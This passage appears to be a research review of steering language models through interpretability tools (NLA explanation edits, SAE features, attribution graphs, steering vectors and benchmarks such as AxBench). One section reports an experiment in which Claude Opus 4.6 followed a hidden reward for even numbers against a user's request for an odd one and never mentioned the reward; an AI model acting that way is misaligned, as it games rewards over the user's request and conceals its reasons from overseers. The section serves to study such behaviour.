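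Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The choice of layer could plausibly explain the difference, since the Opus NLA may not read the layer where that model's plan has the most effect, but the two models differ in many other ways. The researchers also suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may capture it imperfectly.

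| | Feature injection | Text edit |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Lindsey and colleagues | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Poems | 25 | 1 |
| New ending | "rabbit" or "green" | "mouse" and "house" together |
| Layers changed | Several, up to a chosen layer | One |
| Success rate | 70% | About 50% |

The last row doesn't show that features steer better than text, because any of the differences above it could account for the gap. Opus may plan less than Haiku, or in a different layer, and an edit that names two endings may work less well than one that names a single ending. The rates are also subject to sampling error. If 25 poems and two words make 50 trials, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The 50% figure could be quite precise for its one poem, but it doesn't show how the method would do on others.

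### Whether other models plan at the line break

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the feature intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public transcoders. In most experiments, the prompt stopped just before the rhyming word. Injecting a feature for a different rhyme had an effect at only one position, almost always the last token of the prompt, and none at the line breaks. The injected word reached probabilities of 48% and 85% in two of the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and stayed below 1% in the other five.

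A vector added just before a word directly affects the prediction of that word, so any intervention might be strongest at the last token. Jacopin tested this by injecting random features and measuring their effect on the words they promote. Most of them also had their largest effect at the last token, though it was usually far smaller than the effect of the real features. The position where an intervention works best is therefore weak evidence of where the model selects the word. This objection applies less to the original result on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the effective position was a line break several words before the rhyme.

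Jacopin then cut the prompt at the line break, so that the model had to write the whole line, and sampled 8,640 lines from four combinations of model and transcoder. Injecting "around" at the line break of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out," still ended with the rhyme that the poem called for. The injection did not redirect the rhyme in any of the four combinations.

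These failures might only mean that Jacopin picked the wrong features. The public transcoders come without the tracing tools that Lindsey and colleagues used, so Jacopin chose features by the words they promote and would have missed a plan stored in other features. A further experiment on Gemma avoids this problem by using no features. Jacopin took two versions of a poem that differed only in the last word of the third line, and so in the rhyme the fourth line needed, and copied the line-break activations from one version into the other at every layer. Gemma then produced the rhyme from the source version in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying. The difference is within chance, and the design could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

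Jacopin says only that the experiments did not recover planning at the line break, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than these models. Other work also suggests that size matters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom planned far ahead.

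Model size can't be the whole explanation. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, compared models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. They could read the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But when they swapped activations to test whether the models used this information, only Gemma-3-27B did. An NLA could therefore correctly describe a coming rhyme at the line break of a Llama model, and editing that description might still not change the poem.

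Steering vectors have worked on rhymes in more models, but with less precise control. *What's the plan?* (2026) applies difference-of-means steering to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reports evidence of implicit planning across them. Jacopin repeated the procedure on Llama 3.2 3B and saw the rhyme rate fall from 60% to 30%, as the original work had reported, but a similar vector on Gemma 2 2B raised the rate by 20 percentage points. The procedure multiplies every vector by the same number, but the vectors' lengths ranged from 4 to 116 across three models that Jacopin measured, so the same setting can have a weak effect in one model and a very strong one in another. The vectors also only move the model between families of rhymes, whereas the transcoder features and the NLA edit could both select a particular word on Claude.

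### From "rewarded" to "penalized"

When a researcher writes "mouse" into an explanation and the model then writes "mouse", the vector may just be making that word more likely, with no plan involved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and in another experiment they avoid it by editing one thing and measuring something else.

Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. A system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed ahead of the user's message, contained a short formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number and none for an odd one. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but when the formula was present it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's explanations, however, described even numbers as rewarded, suggested that the situation might be a test, and showed no firm commitment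 to odd or even.

The researchers chose a token where the reward information was especially prominent, the closing bracket of a tag in the system prompt. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at that token, so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They did this for five separately sampled explanations, averaged the resulting vectors, and added the average at that token alone. They repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations.

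The edit raised the rate of odd answers more than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number, so the edit probably did not work just by disturbing the model. Because the edit was about rewards and not about which number to give, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the explanation captures a belief about the situation that the model uses to choose its answer.

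Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Because the vector carries whatever the researchers wrote into the explanation, it may act like an extra line in the prompt announcing a penalty for even numbers. We could then conclude that the state at that token affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief. It might equally represent the instructions or be a disposition towards certain answers. Researchers could test this by adding the same vector to a prompt that requests an even number without mentioning rewards. If the model began to give odd numbers, the vector would be supplying the idea of a penalty, much as a prompt does, without needing an existing belief to alter.

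Another possibility is that the edit only erased the information about the reward, without reversing it. Opus gives odd numbers whenever there is no reward formula, so either change would have the same effect. The random vector doesn't rule this out, because the edit subtracts whatever the reconstructor associates with "reward" and so should erase that information much better than a random vector would. It would help to run the experiment in reverse, with a prompt that penalizes even numbers and an edit to "rewarded". If the model then gave even numbers against the user's request, erasing the penalty could not explain the result.

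The behaviour was also fragile before anyone intervened. The share of even answers changed with small details of the prompt, the size of the reward, and even the numerical details of the computation. The researchers could not reliably reproduce the model's preference for even numbers on Anthropic's public API, which counts against the setting more than against the edit. But when a model is this close to switching between two answers, almost any small intervention may change its answer, so the comparison with a random vector is especially important here. The ten repeats don't address this problem, because they vary the wording of the explanations and leave the task unchanged.

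### From Texas to California

Lindsey and colleagues had used features for a similar test, in which the edited concept and the expected answer are different words. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then looked up the capital. To find out, they drew an attribution graph, which estimates which features contributed to one another and to the answer. The graph showed both the two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

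If the graph is right, suppressing the features for Dallas should weaken the features for Texas but not those that prepare the model to name a capital. This happened when the researchers tried it, and the model then named the capitals of other states. When they instead suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they couldn't have adjusted the labels to fit the results.

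Next they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and collected the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The rest of the model had to compute the capital from the new state, as the graph predicted. A vector that only promoted the word "California" wouldn't obviously produce that answer. Similar swaps sometimes needed a stronger intervention when the replacement was not a US state.

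*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* uses the Texas swap as its standard for testing an explanation. The features belong to the transcoder, which only imitates the model, but the answer "Sacramento" comes from the real model. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, the predicted effect would probably not have appeared. However, someone has to trace and label a graph by hand for every prompt. Some of the agreement between a graph and an experiment is also automatic, because Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects on earlier features match the graph. They therefore regard the effect on the model's answer as the most important check.

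In the same study, the researchers showed that one edit can work in several languages. They asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, suppressed the features for opposites, and activated features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in each language. The synonym features had to be at six times their usual activation, which the researchers call unnatural, although the change began at about four times in all three languages.

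Hanna and Ameisen found an effect of this indirect kind in smaller open models. Someone who handles financial records is "an accountant", so a model must anticipate the noun to choose "an" over "a". Qwen-3 14B usually gets this right, and has features for "accountant" that are active before it writes the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely when the models had been right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely when the models had been wrong. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

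The "accountant" features promote "an" mostly through intermediate steps, as in the Texas example, rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that the change could not pass through them, the effect became much weaker. For nouns that take "a", neither intervention had much effect, probably because "a" is the models' default.

### From the Golden Gate Bridge to coffee

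In an earlier and simpler demonstration from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. They also clamped a feature for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum and asked for the best way to a grocery store down the street. The model had previously answered "Walk", and now suggested walking across the bridge. The researchers had labelled both features from the texts that activate them, and they intervened on prompts where the features were inactive. The interventions therefore tested whether the labels could predict the model's behaviour.

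Some of their examples from code are more informative, because the model had to do more than mention a topic. One feature is active on functions that add numbers. When they clamped it at five times its maximum and showed the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and said that the function returns a sum. Another feature responds to errors in code. Clamping it high made the model invent an error message for a correct program. Clamping it at a large negative value made the model ignore a real error and give the result the program would have produced without the error.

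Templeton and colleagues chose these examples for illustration and don't report how often such interventions succeed. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested how well the results carry over to an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a public SAE at each of its 32 layers. The basic method worked. When they turned up a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" changed from a margarita to coffee. Turning it down removed coffee from a sentence about a drink grown in Brazil. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also had the effects their labels suggested.

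Other features were much less predictable. The table gives the strengths as Ronge and colleagues report them, where 0 means no steering.

| Feature label | Unsteered answer | Strength | Steered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | Baseball | 1 | Soccer, then basketball |
| Tennis | Baseball | 2 | Tennis, then other sports |
| Effects of coffee on health | Margarita | 5 | Coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | Margarita | 6 | Hot tea, then coffee |
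| Pigeons and airborne topics | Hummingbird | 2, 5 and 10 | American robin |

The feature for coffee and health began to damage the model's grammar at a strength of 8, so its useful range was narrow. Some other features had no noticeable effect below 10. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic and steering in late layers had little influence, so the middle layers were the best compromise.

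Sometimes a feature's label was wrong, but the effect of steering was consistent with what the feature detected. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also responds to "coffin" because it detects the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", an effect that someone relying on the label would not have expected.

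Like Templeton and colleagues' results, these are examples. Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed and generated 70 tokens for each setting, so each row of the table has only one continuation per strength. Two models with slightly different probabilities can easily name different sports, and the switch from baseball to soccer might disappear over a hundred sampled continuations. The robin is harder to dismiss because it appeared at three strengths. The study shows that failures are easy to find in this model and these SAEs, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

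Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that moderate steering with 29 features left a model's score on a general knowledge test nearly unchanged. In discussing safety margins, Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature with no effect on the model would not change the score either.

### From one success to reliable control

One well-controlled success can show that an internal state affects behaviour. If replacing the Texas features with California features changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", then those features matter to the answer in that prompt, and testing more prompts would not strengthen this conclusion much. Lindsey and colleagues accordingly call their case studies existence proofs. They found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present the successes. This is a reasonable way to show that a mechanism exists, but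 it doesn't establish how often an intervention based on such a graph would work on a new prompt.

Researchers' choices can also make a method look better than it is. In one of the small Qwen models, Jacopin replaced one rhyme feature with another that matched the target word more closely. Steering had made the injected word 3.5 times as likely, and with the new feature it made the word 33,860 times as likely. The word's probability was still only 0.9%, so the ratio was huge mostly because the starting probability was tiny. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25 across Jacopin's experiments. If researchers choose a feature, layer and strength after seeing which ones work, their success rate will be higher than anyone else should expect. To avoid this, they have to make those choices on one set of prompts and measure success on another.

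Showing that a method is reliable also takes many more trials than these demonstrations contain. Of the interventions on Claude, the injection of planned words into 25 poems comes closest to a test of reliability, because the poems were a random sample. It failed 30% of the time. Even if it had worked on all 25 poems, with one trial each, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 11% at 95% confidence. Showing that a method fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row.

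## Benchmarks that compare features with steering vectors, prompting and fine-tuning

A benchmark tests every method on the same large set of concepts with one scoring rule, so it can show how often each method works. Much of the argument about whether SAE features can steer models goes back to AxBench. Wu and colleagues built it because earlier benchmarks had compared only a few methods at a toy scale. They tested the methods on two instruction-tuned Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer.

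The concepts are labels for SAE features, written by language models and published on Neuronpedia. They include references to rental services, mathematical terms related to roots, and phrases about saying or expressing something. For each concept, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection, and had the steered model write up to 128 tokens in reply to each. They tried 14 steering strengths, picked the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

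### How one bad rating sinks an answer

AxBench's judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates each answer from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. Two answers from Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same scheme, show how this works. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. With a feature for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. It got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. The ordinary average of those ratings is 1, but the AxBench score is 0.

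Since the ratings are whole numbers, an answer with no zero ratings scores between 1 and 2. If a method averages 0.165, then between 8% and 17% of its answers had no zero ratings, and the rest scored 0.

### The results for steering and for detection

For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to include the concept in every answer, even where it seems out of context, and the experimenters insert this instruction before the user's request. The three fine-tuning baselines are full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights; LoRA, which trains small additions to them; and LoReFT, which trains a small change to the activations.

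Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, a method that learns one vector w of length 1 for each concept. It gives the activation h at each token a detection score, ReLU(w · h). During training, it averages the k highest detection scores in a text to get m, and replaces every activation h with h + mw. It then adjusts w to make the example texts containing the concept more probable, with a penalty on the detection scores outside the top k. w is therefore trained both to detect the concept and to help produce it. After training, researchers use w like any other steering vector.

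AxBench also tests detection, which is how well each method can tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. It measures this with AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some of the texts without the concept are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in another sense. If the concept is mathematical roots, for example, one of these texts might be about the roots of a tree.

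| Method | Average detection (AUROC) | Average steering score | Steering: 9B, layer 20 | Steering: 9B, layer 31 | Steering: 2B, layer 10 | Steering: 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 | – | – | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
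| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

Prompting clearly performs best on the larger model and roughly ties with LoReFT on the smaller one. The full fine-tuning results cover only 20 concepts on the smaller model. Difference of means beats SAE features on average, but the gap depends on the layer and almost disappears at layer 31 of the larger model, where difference of means is ahead on only 52% of concepts. ReFT-r1 also does much worse at that layer than at layer 20, so the choice of layer can matter about as much as the choice of method.

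The methods rank differently on detection. Difference of means, ReFT-r1 and the linear probe, a classifier trained on the activations, are effectively tied for first place, yet the probe steers worse than an SAE feature. Choosing the SAE feature that best separates the labelled examples raises the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowers the steering score. The detection test is also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scores 0.914 without access to the model. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the model's own representation of a concept.

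Using SAE labels as the list of concepts helps the SAEs by guaranteeing that every concept has a feature, but it hurts them when a label is wrong. The feature will then steer towards something else and score zero, while difference of means and ReFT-r1 are unaffected because they learn from examples written to fit the label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are often shallow and attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to this.

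Wu and colleagues steered with the SAEs by adding a fixed multiple of the feature direction. When they clamped the feature instead, as Templeton and colleagues had done, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088. This is surprising, because the two methods are equivalent at the many tokens where the feature is inactive. They noticed that low clamp values affected the model much as high ones did, but they don't explain why.

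### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Researchers have argued in several replies to AxBench that it used the wrong features. People usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that mainly respond to patterns in the input from features that mainly affect what the model writes next. Few features do both. The first kind is common in early layers and the second in late ones.

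To tell them apart, they use the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into word predictions. This gives a list of the words that the direction promotes. They take the top 20 words for a feature, turn the feature up strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the word from the list that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that word has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary contains V words, the quantity of interest is

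(1 − r/V) × p.

The output score is how much this quantity rises when the feature is turned up. Computing it takes one extra run of the model and no examples of the concept.

One of their examples is a feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary". Its output score is almost zero, and turning it up far enough to have any effect made the model write "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" has an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair. The words that most strongly activate this feature are not about hair, so a label based on them would not have revealed this use.

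Arad and colleagues then ran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features whose output score passed a cutoff.

| SAE features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement. The filtered features beat ReFT-r1's 0.401 at layer 31 and come fairly close to its 0.630 at layer 20. But the filter accounts for only part of the gain. At layer 31, rerunning the test without the filter raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and the strictest filter added only another 0.083. Some of the gain that didn't come from the filter may be due to a difference in how the two groups set the steering strength. Wu and colleagues scaled it to the steering feature's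 highest recorded activation, while Arad and colleagues scaled it to the activation of the strongest feature on the current prompt.

The filter also removes concepts from the test, so the filtered SAE scores cover only concepts whose feature passed, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA cover all 500. In a general sample of features from all layers, a cutoff of 0.01 removed about 60%. The remaining concepts may well be easier for every method, since a feature passes by strongly promoting particular words, and a concept tied to particular words is easy for a model to mention and for a judge to spot. Rescoring the other methods on the same subset would test this.

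### Starting from features that match a tag

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For every SAE feature and every post, they computed the share of tokens at which the feature was active, and they predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored the predictions with a version of the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, adjusted as if every tag occurred in one post in a thousand. The adjustment makes scores for rare and common tags comparable and penalizes false alarms heavily. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best matches between features and tags.

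On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. The result held at layer 32 and at layer 17, which the researchers had left out while developing the method. Removing the filter on output scores made only a modest difference, so features that reliably track a human-assigned tag tend to steer towards it even without a check of their effect on the output. In AxBench, by contrast, choosing features by their ability to detect a concept did not improve steering. A likely reason is that Jørgensen and Hansen could pick the best matches from many combinations of feature and tag, whereas Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on their list.

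That difference also limits how far the study answers AxBench. Someone who wants to steer a model usually starts with a concept and needs a feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen show that many good features exist, but their test leaves out every tag without one. Suppose an SAE scores 0.6, about the same as LoRA, on the concepts it covers well and 0 on the others. At layer 20 of the larger model, difference of means scores 0.322 across all the AxBench concepts, so the SAE would have to cover more than half of them well to match it.

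The comparison with LoRA is also indirect. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where the concepts were Neuronpedia labels, and did not run LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. The tags seem easier than the labels, because prompting scored higher on them too. LoRA and difference of means might have improved on the tags by as much as the SAE features did.

Wu and colleagues write that they chose the steering strength separately for every concept and method, but Jørgensen and Hansen believe that AxBench used a single strength for all features and offer their own tuning for each feature as an improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more thoroughly, trying 20 strengths with about 15 answers each, compared with 14 strengths and five answers each in AxBench, so their choices should be less noisy. As a check, they steered with 100 random features under the original Neuronpedia labels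 and got scores in line with AxBench's. This suggests that most of their gain came from better features and labels rather than better tuning.

Jørgensen and Hansen's method did not transfer to Llama-3.1-8B, which they could not steer well with its public SAEs. They also found that the judge made errors. In one case, a feature matched to the tag "training" made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Such errors lower the scores of any method that expresses a concept indirectly. Jørgensen and Hansen defend SAEs, but they describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be less useful in products than in research.

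### Combining features and building better vectors

AxBench uses only one feature per concept from each SAE, but an SAE often splits a broad concept across several features with similar directions. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, study vectors that sum many features. They rank features by how differently they behave on positive and negative examples, then include some lower-ranked features that point in nearly the same direction as the top ones. They compare the summed vectors with an ordinary difference-of-means vector on three tasks.

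On Llama-2-7B, the combined features did better than difference of means on all three tasks under each of the four ranking rules tested. The largest gain was in changing the sentiment of the model's writing, where the success rate was 45% for difference of means and 67% for the best set of features. On Gemma-2-2B, the features did better at changing sentiment and reducing toxicity, but both methods scored 60% when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned.

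Adding more features eventually stopped helping or made the results worse. Some sets that included randomly chosen lower-ranked features beat the top 100, so the rankings are only a rough guide. The combined vector uses positive and negative examples, as difference of means does, and weights each feature by its average activation on those examples. It is close to a difference of means with parts filtered out, so its success is better evidence for the filtering than for steering with a single labelled feature.

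In one narrow task, vectors built from SAE features have beaten a prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) asked models to write a question about a topic and tried to control the type of question, such as whether it asked about causes, evidence or alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B, vectors made from 100 features beat an explicit instruction for five of the seven types. But Morise used at least 10,000 example texts to build each vector and reported the best score over many steering strengths, with no comparable tuning of the prompt. A more carefully written prompt with a few examples might have done as well.

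Difference of means could also improve. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compares different places to collect activations while keeping the method of intervention fixed. Across three models and four kinds of task, steering worked 20% of the time with activations averaged over answers that showed the wanted behaviour, and 48% of the time with activations from the last token of a prompt that requested it. Both figures are averages over several ways of building a vector, including difference of means.

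Ye and colleagues conclude that states in which the model is about to do something carry much more useful signal than states that record what it has already written. This fits Arad and colleagues' distinction between features that respond to the input and features that affect the output. It may also mean that AxBench underestimates difference of means, because the benchmark's positive examples contain the concept only in the answer, with no request for it in the prompt, and the vector averages activations over whole texts. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have rerun AxBench with activations from just before the answer.

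### Mathematics and formatting

Mentioning a concept is an artificial goal, and a benchmark of useful tasks might rank the methods differently. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) tested single SAE features and difference-of-means vectors on mathematical word problems and on IF-Eval, a set of instructions a program can check, such as writing only in lower case.

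For mathematics, Xie collected activations with and without worked examples in the prompt. Subtracting the averages gave one steering vector. To find an SAE feature, Xie listed the most active features at the last token in both conditions and removed those that appeared in both lists. Adding such a feature at constant strength made the model repeat a single word, such as "Since", so Xie reduced the strength as the answer went on:

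strength at step t = α / (1 + ωt)^k.

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. The intervention therefore mostly influences how the answer begins.

Xie noticed that each vector tended to make the model start with a particular word, and tested the effect of just adding that word to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the right answer appeared somewhere in the output. GSM8K and SVAMP are sets of word problems.

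| Test and model | No steering | Difference of means | Matching word | SAE feature | Matching word | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 2B | 5.8 | 13.0 | 16.4 ("If") | 18.9 | 18.4 ("Since") | 27.3 |
| SVAMP, 2B | 39.7 | 42.2 | 42.3 ("If") | 43.5 | 44.2 ("Since") | 48.5 |
| GSM8K, 9B | 22.4 | 58.7 | 58.2 ("First") | 52.2 | 51.6 ("to") | 69.7 |
| SVAMP, 9B | 64.7 | 56.0 | 57.4 ("First") | 70.8 | 68.3 ("to") | 80.6 |

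Xie concludes that SAE features outperform difference of means at mathematical reasoning, and they do in three of these four rows. But each vector scores within about three points of its matching word, and usually within one, so the experiment mostly compares the effects of starting an answer with "Since" or "If". Neither method improved the model's reasoning more than a simple change to the prompt did, and eight worked examples did much better than both.

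The IF-Eval results are more favourable to steering. Xie removed the instruction from the prompt and tested whether a vector could make Gemma-2-9B follow it anyway. For writing in lower case, difference of means succeeded 96% of the time and the best SAE feature 92%, compared with 80% for the written instruction. For upper case, the SAE feature succeeded 82% of the time, the instruction 70% and difference of means 66%. For JSON output, difference of means reached 98% and the best SAE feature only 44%.

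The SAE method failed completely at making the model include a particular word, because almost the same features were active with and without the instruction. The labels did little to help find good features. The feature that worked best for upper case is labelled as relating to rules and conditions in user agreements, perhaps because legal documents often use capitals. These results come from a single run, so small differences between them may not replicate.

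### What counts as steering equally hard

Every comparison so far depends on how the researchers chose the strength for each method. AxBench tests each method at its best strength. A comparison could instead hold strength constant and measure which direction has more effect, but strength can mean either the length of the added vector or how much it changes the model's predictions.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* that the choice of strength control can change the conclusion. They used pairs of sentences, one that should continue with "is" and one with "are", and tried to switch the model's answer by swapping the values of a fixed group of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They computed those values with the SAE's own encoder and with a least-squares fit, then tested whether both versions had the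 same effect.

On 304 new inputs for Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder's version switched the answer 175 times. The other version, scaled to the same total length, failed to switch 11 of those answers and switched one that the encoder's version had not. When it was scaled to change the model's predictions by the same overall amount, it matched the encoder's version on every input.

However, matching predictions isn't always the better control. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", the two versions agreed most closely when the researchers matched lengths separately at each token. Matching predictions also requires running the model repeatedly on the input being tested, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a way to diagnose differences rather than a practical method.

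The study compares versions of one SAE intervention and doesn't rank SAEs against steering vectors or prompts. But if the choice of control can reverse individual results for the same features, it could easily affect comparisons between directions from different methods.

### Editing a list of words

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, compared methods at equal lengths. It tested SAEs, linear probes, steering vectors, prompting, the logit lens and the tuned lens, which applies a learned linear map before reading off the words. Both lenses produce something close to a text explanation by describing an activation as a score for every word in the vocabulary. To intervene, the researchers raise the score of a chosen word above all the others, then use an approximate inverse of the lens to turn the edited scores back into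 an activation. Editing through an NLA follows the same steps (read, edit, rebuild), but with sentences instead of separate word scores.

Bhalla and colleagues tested ten simple topics, including coffee, chess, snow and San Francisco, on four models from GPT-2-small to Llama-3-8B. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", that a model could answer while bringing in almost any topic. Their first metric, the intervention success rate, is how often the topic word appears in the next 30 tokens. The second is the trade-off between success and coherence, which a Llama model scores for each answer. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model.

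The lenses did best among the internal methods available for all four models. The logit lens succeeded about half the time and the tuned lens about 60% of the time while keeping coherence within one point of its normal level. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger changes to the activation to reach a reasonable success rate. ReFT-r1, which was available only for Gemma-2-2B, was the only internal method that could beat the lenses on that model. Prompting balanced success and coherence better than any of these methods.

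SAEs do worse partly because of how steering strength is measured. Bhalla and colleagues replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and don't add back the reconstruction error, so the activation has already changed before they edit any feature. When strength is measured by the length of the change, this error counts as steering even though it has nothing to do with the topic. They also blame inaccurate labels. For example, one feature labeled as being about coffee sometimes produced text about beans instead.

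The success rate also favours the lenses, because the test checks for a particular word and the lenses directly promote it. Results were much less consistent on broader targets, where prompting generally did best. The researchers could not use the logit lens to make a model write in French, since no short list of words represents the language. When the target was religion, an SAE intervention made one model write that the piano "is actually a Christian Muslim", while the logit lens produced a plausible sentence about photographing God's creation.

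The edits from the lenses were almost at right angles to those from the SAEs, even when both succeeded, so there may be no single direction for "yoga" that every method could find. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs, probes and steering vectors tend to capture text the model has already read, while the lenses tend to capture what it will write next.

### No benchmark scores for edited explanations

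None of these benchmarks includes edited NLA explanations. AxBench and the study of lenses came out before NLAs existed, and the later replies to AxBench are about SAE features and steering vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not aim to beat existing steering methods, and their results for a rhyme and a choice of number can't be converted into an AxBench score. HyperSteer also turns text into a steering vector, but the text is a request rather than a description of an activation.

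The results for lenses show that editing a description made of words can change what a model writes, at least for simple topics. It's unclear from these results whether longer descriptions would do better. An NLA could describe French or a legal tone, which a list of words can't easily do, but its reconstructor was trained to rebuild whole activations, not to promote particular words. To compare the methods directly, researchers would have to train a new NLA or rerun the other methods on a newer model, because the NLAs on Neuronpedia are for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, while AxBench uses Gemma-2.

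## Models trained to turn a written request into an intervention

In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a network to turn a written request, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", into a steering vector. Unlike edited NLA explanations, this network has AxBench scores.

### HyperSteer

HyperSteer is a hypernetwork, a network whose output becomes part of another network. It starts as a copy of the model it will steer, with some of the later layers removed. It takes the request as input, and a small final network turns HyperSteer's activation at the last token into a vector Δ. The researchers add Δ to the steered model's layer-20 residual stream at every token.

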